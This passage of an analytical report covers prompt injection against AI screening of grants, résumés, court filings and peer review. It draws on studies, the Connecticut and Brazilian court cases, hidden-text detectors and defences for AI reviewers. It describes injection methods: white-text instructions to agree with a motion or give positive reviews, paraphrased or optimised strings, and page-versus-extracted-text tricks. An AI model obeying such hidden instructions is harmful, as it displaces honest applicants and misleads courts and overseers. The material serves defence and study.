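Rejecting half of all proposals early is not unusual. NIH review groups generally discuss only the top half of their applications, according to Mondaq's *End Of The Score?* (2026). But human reviewers first read and score every application and write critiques, which the applicant receives. CRANE's original process removed the human reading as well as the discussion.

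A model must be very accurate to screen out half of all proposals. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers of 4,000 social science proposals. If a model agreed with a human reviewer no better than that, and both sets of scores followed a bell curve, rejecting the model's bottom half would remove about 36% of the proposals that the reviewer placed in the top tenth. Neither score is necessarily right, and a good model might agree more closely with a panel's average. Even so, a model as reliable as a typical human reviewer should not reject half the proposals on its own.

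If the new reviewers in CRANE's reassessment do not know which proposals the model rejected, the number of rejected proposals that now win funding would directly measure the model's wrong rejections. Funders rarely have such evidence, and it would be most useful if CRANE published it with the number of proposals in each group.

UKRI's retrospective trial will produce similar evidence without putting any applicant at risk. It can show how many funded projects a model would have rejected, but not whether the model would have found better projects among those that people turned down, because nobody funded that work. Past decisions are also an imperfect standard because reviewers agree so little.

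### Taking money from a fixed budget

Grant applicants compete for a fixed sum, often in a call that runs only once a year, so a project that loses out to a proposal with an inflated score may never happen. By contrast, a journal can often publish one more good paper, and an author rejected by one journal can submit to another.

Suppose 1,000 applicants compete for 100 grants, and each has a 10% chance of winning one. Twenty of them then raise their chance to 40% by manipulating their proposals. These figures are illustrative, since no experiment has measured how much manipulation changes funding decisions.

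| Applicants | Expected grants without manipulation | Expected grants with manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 who manipulate | 2 | 8 |
| 980 others | 98 | 92 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Together, the other applicants lose an expected six grants, which would total €3 million if each grant were worth €500,000. In general, if m applicants raise their chance of funding from p to q, the others together lose an expected m(q − p) grants, however many applicants there are.

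No individual applicant could see the loss. The average chance for the other 980 would fall from 10% to about 9.4%, and 882 of them would be rejected on average even without manipulation. Those who lost a grant to manipulation would receive the same rejection letter as other unsuccessful applicants. The funder would still see 100 awards and a normal success rate.

Human review after an AI triage limits the damage. Suppose instead that a model passes exactly half of the 1,000 proposals to human reviewers, who award the 100 grants without seeing its scores. Manipulation raises the 20 applicants' chance of passing from 50% to 90%, so eight more of them get through and eight honest proposals are rejected. The reviewers fund one in five of the proposals they read, so even if the eight extra proposals are as good as the rest, they will win fewer than two grants on average. But no person will read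 the eight honest proposals they displaced.

The "la Caixa" models do not filter out a fixed number of proposals, so, as at Agents4Science, a manipulated proposal that gets through does not displace another. It can take funding from others only if it also passes full review and an interview.

Small calls are more exposed. CRANE (2026) offered up to £580,000 for projects due to start between October and December, probably in the call in question. Each project could receive at most £50,000, so a single undeserved award of that size would take almost a tenth of the money.

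### No reported manipulation, and no reported tests

No funder appears to have reported finding a hidden instruction in a proposal or published a test of its screening system with manipulated proposals. The lack of reports is weak evidence that applicants are not trying to manipulate AI screening. Lin and reporters could search public preprints for hidden text, but funders keep proposals confidential, so only their staff and reviewers could find it there.

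Confidentiality also makes independent testing difficult. The Swedish study used medical fellowship applications from 1994, which researchers could obtain because Sweden gives the public a right to see official records. Outsiders cannot access the texts of the "la Caixa" proposals. Researchers who want to test manipulation on recent proposals will usually need a funder's cooperation.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that someone might "game" their filter with a nonsensical proposal written to avoid a flag. They argue that expert reviewers would quickly reject such a proposal, so the final outcome would not change. This is a good answer for nonsense, but a mediocre proposal reworded to resemble past winners is a more realistic threat, since reviewers might respond to some of the same wording.

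The "la Caixa" models are probably less vulnerable to hidden instructions than a chatbot is, because they classify text and do not carry out requests. A hidden request for a high score would only add a few words to the text being classified. Those words could still change the result by accident, and rewording the visible text could also change it, because the models classify a proposal by its resemblance to earlier ones. A funder that replaced them with a chatbot might get more detailed assessments, but they would be more vulnerable to hidden instructions, a weakness that controlled tests have found in AI reviews of papers.

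UKRI's trial will not measure this risk if it uses past applications unchanged. Most of those applicants had no reason to think a model would read their proposals, so few would have tailored them to one. UKRI could add altered copies of the same applications, some with hidden instructions and some with reworded summaries, and compare the model's conclusions with those for the originals. The altered copies would not be considered for funding, so the test could not cause any applicant to lose a grant.

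## Hidden instructions in job applications and court filings

A language model may also read job applications and court filings before a person does, or instead of one. Applicants who don't get an interview usually hear very little from the employer. In a lawsuit, each side receives the other's filings and has a strong interest in finding fault with them.

### Nearly 200,000 résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that collaborated on the study. Some came from a product that matches applicants to jobs. The rest, the oldest from 2019, came from applicant tracking systems, which employers use to store and sort applications.

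The team's detector first looked for text that a person would probably miss, such as letters that were tiny or almost the same colour as the page. A language model then classified this text as either an attempt to influence screening or a harmless quirk of the file. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

Few of these contained instructions. More than 90% had only hidden professional content, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's percentages.

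| Source | Résumés | Flagged | Share of flagged résumés with instructions | Résumés with hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-matching product, July 2024 to November 2025 | 83,277 | 993 (1.19%) | 9.5% | About 94 (0.11%) |
| Applicant tracking systems, July 2019 to December 2025 | 113,405 | 1,037 (0.91%) | 4.3% | About 45 (0.04%) |
| Both | 196,682 | 2,030 (1.03%) | 6.8% | About 139 (0.07%) |

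About one résumé in 1,400 therefore contained an instruction to a model. Duke University's press release about the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that at least 1% of résumés contained hidden instructions, which is right only if a concealed list of programming languages counts as an instruction.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% estimate a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some hidden text. But it also produced false positives. After checking samples by hand, the researchers estimated that 86% of its flags were correct. They also found no hidden text in 100 résumés that neither this detector nor a second one had flagged. With a sample that small, up to about 3% of the unflagged résumés could still have contained hidden text, which would be more than the detector caught. The true share could therefore be slightly below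 1% or well above it.

Evidence that the practice is growing is also mixed. In the tracking systems, the detector flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in each half-year through 2023. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the job-matching product, the rate fell from around 1.5% to 1.0% over 17 months. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, and Duke University said in its release that the trend is accelerating. The estimated number of flagged résumés in the job-matching product grew, but only because total applications rose faster than the rate fell.

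Applicants were hiding keywords in 2019, well before LLM-based screening became common, to fool software that searched for particular words. Nontechnical applicants also hide text in their résumés. Applicants from the technology industry did so at close to the average rate, although Lin had suggested that hidden text in preprints might depend on the skills and habits of computer scientists.

### Does hidden text win interviews?

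The résumé study cannot answer this question. The files had no record of who got an interview, and the team chose not to test hidden text on live screening systems because that could have harmed real applicants.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden keywords may work better than hidden instructions. Many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then compare those fields with the job's requirements. An instruction fits none of the fields and may disappear at that stage, while a hidden skill goes into the skills field like any other. The team did not test this hypothesis, although *ResumeShield* (2026) presents it as a finding of their study.

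Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, ran controlled experiments on ranking. Self-promotional text inserted into résumés reliably moved applicants up when the candidates were about equally good and few of them used it. The advantage collapsed as more applicants did the same, because a boost that everybody gets leaves the order unchanged. When candidates differed more in quality, the text helped less on average, but a weaker candidate sometimes overtook a stronger one.

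If these results carry over to real hiring, a rate of 1% is close to the best case for a manipulator, because employers often have many similar applicants for a junior post and hardly any of the others will have used hidden instructions. But the effect depends heavily on the screening model. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, tested hidden instructions in about 40,000 grading trials and found negligible effects on most of the newest models. However, Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to long instructions placed in some positions, and GPT-4o mini was highly susceptible.

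Applicants' success stories are weak evidence that hidden instructions work. One man posted online that he had put an instruction in tiny white text and got an interview within a day, with two more scheduled that week. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether the text caused the interviews. People whose hidden text didn't work also have less reason to post about it.

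### Why rejected applicants rarely learn what happened

The man who got three interviews couldn't have found out either. Zhang and colleagues assume that applicants know AI screening is common but cannot observe the system or send it test questions. Authors rejected by a conference normally receive the reviews and can see if a reviewer misread a table, but job applicants often receive a form rejection or no reply.

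The employer may not know much more than the applicant. One piece of software extracts the text, another compares it with the job description, and a recruiter looks at the top of the resulting list. If the extraction software garbled an applicant's work history, the recruiter would see only a low-ranked candidate and have no particular reason to open the file. The EU's limit on fully automated decisions may not help the applicant, because the employer could argue that a recruiter made the final choice.

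An applicant displaced by somebody else's hidden text knows even less, because applicants do not see each other's résumés. The same is true of honest applicants in grant triage. Employers have a reason to look for hidden text, since a bad hire harms them, and some find it. *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* (Srivastava, 2026) reports that the chief executive of a captioning company found a hidden prompt in an application for a legal and compliance job. But an employer who finds such a prompt can reject that applicant and has no need to work out whom earlier hidden prompts displaced.

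### The Connecticut filings

In October 2025 Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut's Superior Court, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other claims. The clerk denied his request for a default, a ruling against a defendant who has failed to respond as required. On 24 July 2026 he filed a new motion for default that included instructions in tiny white text for any AI model reading it to agree with the motion and treat the clerk's denial as a mistake to correct. A second filing that day included a shorter version of the instructions.

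Judge Walter Spader found the text while reading the filings on paper. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), he noticed odd stretches of white space and looked more closely. On 31 July he ordered Elliott to explain himself at a hearing on 4 August and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid text in three more filings, two of them on the morning of the hearing. This hidden text contained a line of nonsense, a greeting and a link to a video, but no instructions to a model.

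At the hearing, Elliott said that he had been auditing the court's AI systems. Some earlier orders had consisted only of the word "DENIED", and he wanted to check whether anyone was reading his filings. He described the later messages as a joke. Spader did not find this credible. In his decision of 6 August, he wrote that Elliott could have raised the use of AI in plain, visible words, and that hiding the instruction was itself evidence of a malicious purpose (quoted at length in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*).

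Elliott's defence resembles the one that some preprint authors gave, and has the same fault. He told 404 Media (*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*) that only two outcomes were possible. Either the court used no AI and nobody would ever find the text, or an AI system would process the text and so reveal that it existed. But a person found it by eye. Processing by an AI system would not have revealed much either, because a ruling in his favour could have come from a judge who agreed with him, and a model could have read the instruction and ignored it. When 404 Media gave ChatGPT the motion and asked for a decision, it ruled against Elliott. When asked about hidden text, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the instruction and disregarded it.

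Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text could not have affected the ruling. Spader had denied the motion after reading a printed copy, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. He still punished the attempt by withdrawing Elliott's permission to file electronically. Elliott must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper, which suits the offence because a scanner cannot pick up white text printed on white paper. His case continues and he paid no fine. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) calls this outcome generous, because Elliott carried on after the warning.

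Connecticut had recently adopted a rule on AI in court documents, but it covers model output, such as invented case citations, and not hidden instructions, a gap similar to the one in publishers' AI policies in 2025. Spader relied instead on a court's general power over its own proceedings and on the duty to be honest with the court. He found no earlier American decision on the issue.

He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side contacts the judge without the other side's knowledge. Courts forbid this because the opponent cannot answer an argument they have not seen. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* treats the comparison as the most significant part of the decision. The comparison explains why the attempt was wrong even though no AI read the text, but it depends on there being an opposing party. An author who hides text in a manuscript also communicates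 in secret, but peer review has no opposing party with a right to reply.

### Earlier cases in Brazil

Spader also cited a May 2026 decision by a labour court in the Brazilian state of Pará on hidden white text in a claim against an employer. Galileu, an AI tool that the labour courts use, flagged the text and alerted the judge, according to AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that the court fined two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim and referred them for discipline.

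The hidden text was probably aimed at a model used by the employer's lawyers, although most accounts describe it as an attempt to manipulate the court's system. Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026) reports that the text contained instructions to write a superficial defence and leave the supporting documents unchallenged, and judges do not write defences.

A second case followed in Bahia in July. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, reports that Galileu again detected the text and that the court fined the lawyer.

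### Opponents and overseers

The table compares the three settings when somebody manipulates an AI model's assessment successfully.

| Setting | Who gains | Who loses | Who has a motive to look | Can the loser appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | The author | Authors whose papers miss out, and readers | Editors and organisers | Sometimes, but authors who miss out don't know the cause |
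| Hiring | The applicant | Other applicants, and the employer after a bad hire | The employer and its software supplier | Rarely, and often without knowing the reasons |
| Court | The party who filed the document | The opposing party | The opposing party and the court | Usually, to a higher court |

In court, a single opponent bears most of the loss from a hidden instruction. That opponent already has a copy of the filing, knows the dispute well, and can complain to a judge, who must respond. In peer review and hiring, the loss usually falls on people who have never seen the document, or is spread across so many people that nobody notices it. Rival authors would have a reason to inspect each other's manuscripts, but most journals and many conferences keep submissions confidential, which is also one reason the share of manipulated papers is unknown.

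Opponents may have an even stronger motive to look for hidden text in patent law. Bush and Gray argue that hidden text meant to steer a patent examiner's AI tools could make the patent unenforceable if someone later proved that it was intended to deceive and had affected the decision. A company accused of infringement would therefore have good reason to search the file, perhaps years after the examiner finished with it.

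So far, though, this advantage has been mostly theoretical. Spader found the Connecticut text himself a week after Elliott filed it, and no account credits the defendant's lawyers with noticing it. In both Brazilian cases, the court's software detected the hidden text. Lawyers had little reason to search for hidden text before these cases became known, and more of them may do so now. Spader warned lawyers to be careful about giving their AI tools material from the other side, including witness statements and expert reports. Bush and Gray advise companies to compare the visible page with the text that software extracts from it.

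Hidden text can also deceive the opposing side. If its lawyers rely on a model to summarise a filing, and the text leads the model to leave out the weak points, they may never read the page closely enough to notice. Scrutiny by opponents also protects unevenly, because a party without a lawyer may not know that such text exists. Opponents will also not report hidden text that happens to help them.

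Overseers can check every document the same way, regardless of who filed it. CNJ (2026), a note from Brazil's National Justice Council, describes prompt injection as no longer a hypothetical threat and supports a security programme against it. According to STJ's *Ata da Reuniao da Comissao de tecnologia* (2026), the minutes of a committee at Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the court already uses its AI machines to analyse prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their detector could process all of the nearly 200,000 résumés for only about $20.

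An overseer has no stake in any particular document and may look only for what it expects. Zhang and colleagues tested two general-purpose detectors on résumés. The detectors caught only 5% and 7% of the hidden text, because they were built to recognise commands and most of the text was keywords. A rival applicant, by contrast, would care as much about an invented qualification as about an instruction.

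People wrongly accused of hiding text also need a chance to answer. If 14% of the detector's flags are mistaken, about 280 of the 2,030 flagged applicants had hidden nothing improper. Decorative lettering and watermark fragments left by file conversion were common causes of false flags. The study's flags affected no hiring decisions, but hireEZ has since built the detector into its working systems. The judge gave Elliott a written order describing the suspicious text and held a hearing before imposing any penalty, but an employer could discard a flagged résumé without telling the applicant why.

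## Automatic checks on manuscripts and AI reviewers

A detector practical to run on nearly 200,000 résumés would also be practical for a conference, which has far fewer files. But papers are harder to check because they are longer and full of equations and unusual fonts, and because some discuss prompt injection openly.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Hidden text is in the file but not visible on the page, so software can find it by comparing the two. It extracts the text from the file, then runs optical character recognition (OCR) on an image of each page. Words that appear only in the text extracted from the file are hidden. This works however the author hid them.

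*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages close in meaning to any of ten phrases typical of hidden instructions, then runs OCR on only those parts of the page. It reports only words that are both suspicious and hidden, so a paper that prints examples of prompt injection in visible text should pass. All six documents with visible instructions passed in Murray's test.

Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025. It flagged three of them (0.092%), all wrongly, because the OCR had misread unusual characters or very small print. It also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that Murray collected, mostly CVs and preprints. But Murray found most of these by searching Google for well-known phrases, so the collection would contain few instructions worded in other ways.

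It is similarly unclear why the tool found no hidden prompts in the ICML papers, which Murray chose because the organisers had reported such prompts in some of them. The authors may have removed the prompts from their final versions, or the tool may have missed them.

The tool took 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, 20,000 papers would take one laptop about 16 days, or 20 laptops less than a day.

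Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, built a scanner that inspects the structure of the file without making images. It takes under 0.3 seconds per paper, while full OCR takes more than 20 seconds on the same hardware. They also catalogued 25 ways in which the extracted text can differ from the page, some of which involve no hidden text. A file can display one word and give software another, or supply the columns of a table in a different order. An author could use these differences to change the result a model reads without giving it any instruction, and a search for suspicious phrases would miss the change.

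The scanner's weakness is false alarms. Liu and Ming ran it on 4,722 public papers from security and AI venues, treating the papers as harmless.

| Feature found in the file | Share of papers flagged |
|---|---|
| Text that replaces the visible words on extraction | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.11% |
| Ambiguous reading order | 3.08% |
| Fonts that software may decode wrongly | 6.81% |

Liu and Ming inspected 30 of the font flags and found all of them harmless. Most came from LaTeX, the typesetting system that many computer scientists use. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a closer look, not to block submissions.

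Checking both a file's structure and its wording may detect hidden instructions better than checking either alone. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, generated 29,322 short documents, such as memos, forms and course handouts, and hid instructions in a third of them. A detector that used both structure and wording correctly classified 95.9% of a test set split evenly between manipulated files and matched harmless ones. Detectors that used only structure were weak, and a ready-made classifier given only the extracted text missed most of the instructions. Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that their detector would do as well on real documents, and a one-page memo is much simpler than a conference paper.

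### Scanning for text addressed to a model

An organiser can also search the extracted text for instructions to an AI reviewer, hidden or not. Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to do this in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* One, a pattern search, finds the passages closest in meaning to known hidden instructions and has a language model check whether each is a real instruction. Another gives a language model the paper and asks it to look for manipulation. The table shows the share of manipulated papers each method found and the share of clean papers it wrongly flagged.

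| Test | Pattern search: found | Pattern search: false alarms | Model as judge: found | Model as judge: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, with familiar and new manipulations | 93% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 17 real preprints from Lin's list | 100% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Instructions paraphrased to differ from known ones | 100% | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Meaningless strings tuned to raise scores | 95% | 2% | 75% | 8% |

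The model acting as judge flagged every clean paper in the main test and none in two of the others, so a single trial is weak evidence of how it would behave at a conference. The pattern search was more consistent. Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction that it produced no false positives, which is true of the main test but not of the last two. A general moderation filter, designed to catch harmful content, found almost nothing in any test.

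The result for real preprints is weaker than it looks because Lin found only six distinct texts in the 18 papers on the list, so the 17 preprints amount to at most six separate tests. Zhao and colleagues also checked 30 clean papers about attacks on AI systems, which are full of suspicious language. Neither method flagged any of them, though with only 30 papers the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 10%.

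Publishers already screen manuscripts for other problems. *Springer Nature donates its unique AI tool that identifies problematic text* (2025) announced that a detector of AI-generated nonsense would join the STM Integrity Hub, a screening service that publishers share. *Springer Nature expands its portfolio of research integrity tools* (2025) describes a second tool, which looks for odd phrases, such as "counterfeit consciousness" in place of "artificial intelligence", that suggest an author used paraphrasing software to evade a plagiarism check. Neither tool is likely to catch a hidden request for praise, which is usually in ordinary English.

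Publishers could also search for hidden instructions at the same stage, and Lin called for coordinated screening at submission portals. The search needs to run on the author's original file, because organisers may have added their own hidden text to the reviewers' copies, as ICML did in 2026.

### How many flags are false

Suppose a conference receives 20,000 papers and 200 of them (1%) are manipulated. A scanner that detects 90% of manipulated papers will flag 180 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 19,800 honest papers, that adds another 198. More than half of the 378 flagged papers will then be honest.

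If a share p of papers is manipulated, the scanner correctly flags a share d of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The share of flags that are correct is then pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). The table keeps d at 90% and varies p and f.

| Papers manipulated | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.092%, as in Murray's ICML test | 180 | 18 | 91% |
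| 1% | 1% | 180 | 198 | 48% |
| 1% | 5%, the pattern search's highest rate | 180 | 990 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18 | 200 | 8% |

The manipulation rate in the last row may be the most realistic, since only about 0.07% of the résumés in the hiring study contained hidden instructions. A flag is weaker evidence of manipulation when manipulation is rarer.

A person therefore has to check each flagged paper before anyone accuses its authors. This need not take long if the scanner marks the passage. The person checking also has to consider what the text was for. Murray found one preprint whose hidden text only asked AI reviewers to include a telltale phrase, so that the authors could detect them. ICML's 2025 statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, accepts hidden prompts with that purpose.

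The scanner in the example also misses 20 manipulated papers, which go on to the AI reviewer as if they were clean.

### Controlling what the model reads

An organiser can protect the model from undetected hidden text by giving it only what a person would see. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against differences between the page and the extracted text, provided the system always reads images of the pages. They tested seven commercial AI services through the services' APIs, and between 12 and 21 of the 25 kinds of difference got through to each.

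The software around a model can matter more than the model. With Gemini 3, 12 kinds of manipulation got through the developer interface, but none got through the web chat when the test files were short, apparently because the chat service was reading page images. The service did not handle every document this way. In one test 21 kinds got through, and the user had no sign that anything had changed. An organiser would be safer making the page images itself than relying on a supplier to do so.

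Reading page images costs more than reading extracted text, especially for long papers, and the model may misread equations or tables. Figures also remain a possible route for manipulation. Zhao and colleagues altered figures in ways people would not notice, which raised the total of eight review scores by 9 to 14 points, or between one and two points per score. They tested this only on open-weight models, most of them small.

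An organiser who has to use extracted text can remove suspicious instructions before the review. *Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DeepSeek-Chat and 100 ICLR papers. The average rating was 7.06 without hidden text and 10.00 with it. The last two columns of the table count papers rated more than 1.5 points above or below their rating without hidden text.

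| Defence | Instructions detected | Average rating | Rated too high | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and score in one request | 99 | 7.27 | 25 | 17 |
| Detect and remove first, then score | 88 | 7.38 | 12 | 0 |
| The same, with the detector given the role of reviewer | 97 | 7.14 | 3 | 0 |

In the first row, the average rating is almost back to normal, but 42 of the 100 papers have ratings that are far off. The model detected nearly every instruction but was still influenced by some, and in other cases it seems to have overcorrected. Removing the instructions before scoring prevented most of these errors. All 100 papers contained an instruction, so the test does not measure how often the detector would remove an honest author's words.

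These detection rates apply to fairly crude instructions. When Zhou and colleagues used instructions written to escape notice, the one-request defence detected only 24 of 100.

The organiser can also mark the manuscript as material to assess and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside it. This takes almost no effort, but in Zhao and colleagues' test such warnings reduced the attacks' success rate by at most five percentage points and also lowered the scores of honest papers.

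Training can make the separation more reliable. Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeReview*, trained one model to write manipulative instructions and another to produce the same review with or without them, improving each in turn. They report that the trained reviewer accepted fewer manipulated papers and kept its ranking closer to human scores than other defences did. The training is designed only to keep reviews stable, so a model that misjudged an honest paper before training may still misjudge it afterwards. Organisers also need a model they can retrain, which usually rules out commercial chatbots.

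None of these measures stops persuasive rewording, because the text of a reworded abstract matches the visible page and contains no instruction to remove. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that stylistic rewriting can raise AI scores, but they trained their reviewer only against inserted instructions.

### Comparing several reviews

One possible check on rewording is to have several models review the same paper and look for unusual disagreement. Existing measurements of how manipulations carry over between models give some idea of how well this would work.

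Zhou and colleagues tuned hidden instructions on each of three models, then tested them on all three. Without manipulation, GPT-5 gave an average rating of 5.73, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Chat gave about 7. One set of instructions raised DeepSeek's average to 10.00 but GPT-5's only to 5.88. An organiser comparing the models' ratings would probably notice that gap of more than four points, since the gap without manipulation is 1.3. Another set raised all three averages by between 2.1 and 2.7 points, and the gap grew only to 1.8. Comparing the models would then reveal little, and their agreement might make the paper look better than a single high score would.

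Models can share a bias because their developers train them on much of the same public text and on similar judgements about what makes a good answer. Abstracts tuned to score well with one model often score higher with others too. Models from the same company may also share the software that reads files. Liu and Ming found that the same 15 kinds of difference got through to three versions of Claude, despite the models' varying capability. Using three models from one company therefore adds little protection against hidden text. Models from different companies are a better choice, but their standards differ, so the organiser first needs to know how much their scores normally differ.

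Another option is to have a model restate each abstract neutrally several times, then have the AI reviewer score the paper with each version. If the author tuned the original wording to raise the AI reviewer's score, the submitted version should score higher than the restatements. However, an honest author's abstract would also score higher if it were unusually well written. The organiser could avoid accusing anyone by using the average score across all versions, which would reduce the advantage of any particular wording.

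This idea needs testing, because a restatement might keep whatever made the model rate the original highly. It would also multiply the cost. At AAAI's price of just under a dollar per review, reviewing five versions each of 20,000 papers would cost up to $100,000.

### Testing the system before use

An organiser can find many of these weaknesses before launch by making manipulated copies of past papers and comparing their reviews with those of the originals, keeping everything else the same. Li and colleagues did this in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. The model should also review each unaltered paper twice, to show how much its scores vary without any manipulation.

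The test should include harmless files that the organiser has edited in similar ways, or a scanner may learn only to recognise edited files. A simple word-frequency detector in Thienpreecha and Subramanian's study classified every new file correctly, but further checks showed that it relied on accidental features of the test documents. Its perfect score was therefore no evidence of how well it would work elsewhere.

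Organisers also need to send test files to the model by the route they will use in practice. Liu and Ming found that 21 of their 25 kinds of difference got through to GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's own service, but 17 got through to the same model on Microsoft's cloud. With the newer GPT-5.5, 18 got through on OpenAI's service. Another conference's test may therefore not apply, and organisers should repeat their own whenever the supplier changes the model or the software around it.

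Even if none of 300 manipulated papers gets a better review, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and that estimate covers only the manipulations the team thought to include. The fall in detection from 99 to 24 in Zhou and colleagues' study shows how much the choice of manipulations matters. People who did not build the system are more likely to try something its designers overlooked.

Getting four AI reviews for each of 300 papers (two of the unaltered paper, one of a copy with hidden text and one of a reworded copy) would cost less than $1,200 at AAAI's price. The results for the reworded copies would take more work to interpret, because specialists would have to read both versions and judge whether the rewording improved the paper.

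## Human audit of AI reviews

Automatic checks miss some manipulated papers and cannot show whether an AI review of an honest paper is right. A human audit, in which people independently check a sample of AI reviews or the decisions based on them, can help with both problems. How much it helps depends largely on whether the auditors have already seen the AI review.

### Approving a review and judging a paper

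An editor who approves an AI review because it seems sensible has checked only that it is plausible. Reading the paper first and recording a judgement gives the editor something to compare the review with. This matters most for manipulated papers, because an inflated review can be so fluent, detailed and consistent that nothing in it looks wrong to someone who has not read the paper.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision, people who monitor a system and step in on exceptions, and people who review its overall performance. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, calls a nominal human check weak evidence unless people have the time, authority and information to correct the system. An area chair who must approve each decision on dozens of papers before a deadline may have the authority but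 lack the time and information.

People also tend to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The strength of this automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI tool showed them a wrong answer.

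Some systems therefore make people judge first. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-assessment tool that hides the AI's results until reviewers have finished their evaluations, then shows the two side by side. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned pilot in which 50 students will submit a locked first review before half of them receive AI feedback. The pilot has no results yet, and the researchers acknowledge it is too small to establish safety.

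A review may not be fully independent even if it is locked before the reviewer sees the AI report. Gans (2026) warns in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* that knowing in advance which issues the report will cover can change what reviewers investigate. For example, a reviewer who expects a model to check the statistics may skip them.

### Do AI reviews change people's judgements?

The best-known evidence comes from ICLR 2024. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2024; journal version Russo, Horta Ribeiro et al., October 2025) used a detector to estimate that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews with AI assistance. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time. On average, AI-assisted reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale.

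The team matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had only human reviews. Both papers had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6, the acceptance rate was 73.6% for those with only human reviews and 4.9 points higher for those with an AI-assisted review.

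The higher scores could account for most of the average difference in acceptance odds. ICLR papers had almost four reviews each, so an extra 0.14 points on one review raises a paper's average by about 0.04. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) estimated how strongly average scores predicted acceptance at ICLR in 2024 and 2025. By that estimate, a 0.04-point rise would increase the odds of acceptance by about 13%, close to the 13.8% that Russo Latona and colleagues found. This rough calculation suggests that area chairs need not have found the AI-assisted text especially persuasive. It does not explain the larger effect on borderline papers, where the odds rose by 31%.

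Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviewers were lenient mainly towards weak papers. When another human reviewer had given a paper 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews scored it 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but the gap almost disappeared for better papers. GPT-4o working alone was far more lenient, giving nearly every ICLR 2025 paper a 6 or a 7 and scoring human-written papers about 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did. AI-assisted reviewers scored human-written papers only about 0.24 points higher, so either they corrected most of the model's leniency or many of them used it only for writing. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026), which also studied ICLR and NeurIPS reviews, supports the second explanation.

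Area chairs also use AI. Sharma and colleagues detected substantial AI text in up to 49% of area chairs' final summaries for ICLR 2025. Among papers with the same average and spread of scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the summary was AI-assisted. The area chairs were probably not copying a model's recommendations, though, because when GPT-4o wrote its own summaries for 230 papers, it recommended accepting only 19% of them, while the conference had accepted 46.5%.

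These results are all correlations. Reviewers and area chairs chose whether to use AI, and lenient or hurried people may be more likely to use it. Matching papers removes many differences between the papers, but not between the people who reviewed them. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in ICML's randomised trial, but they varied whether reviewers were allowed to use AI, not whether they saw an AI review. The near-zero effect on scores is therefore weak evidence about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first judgement one sees.

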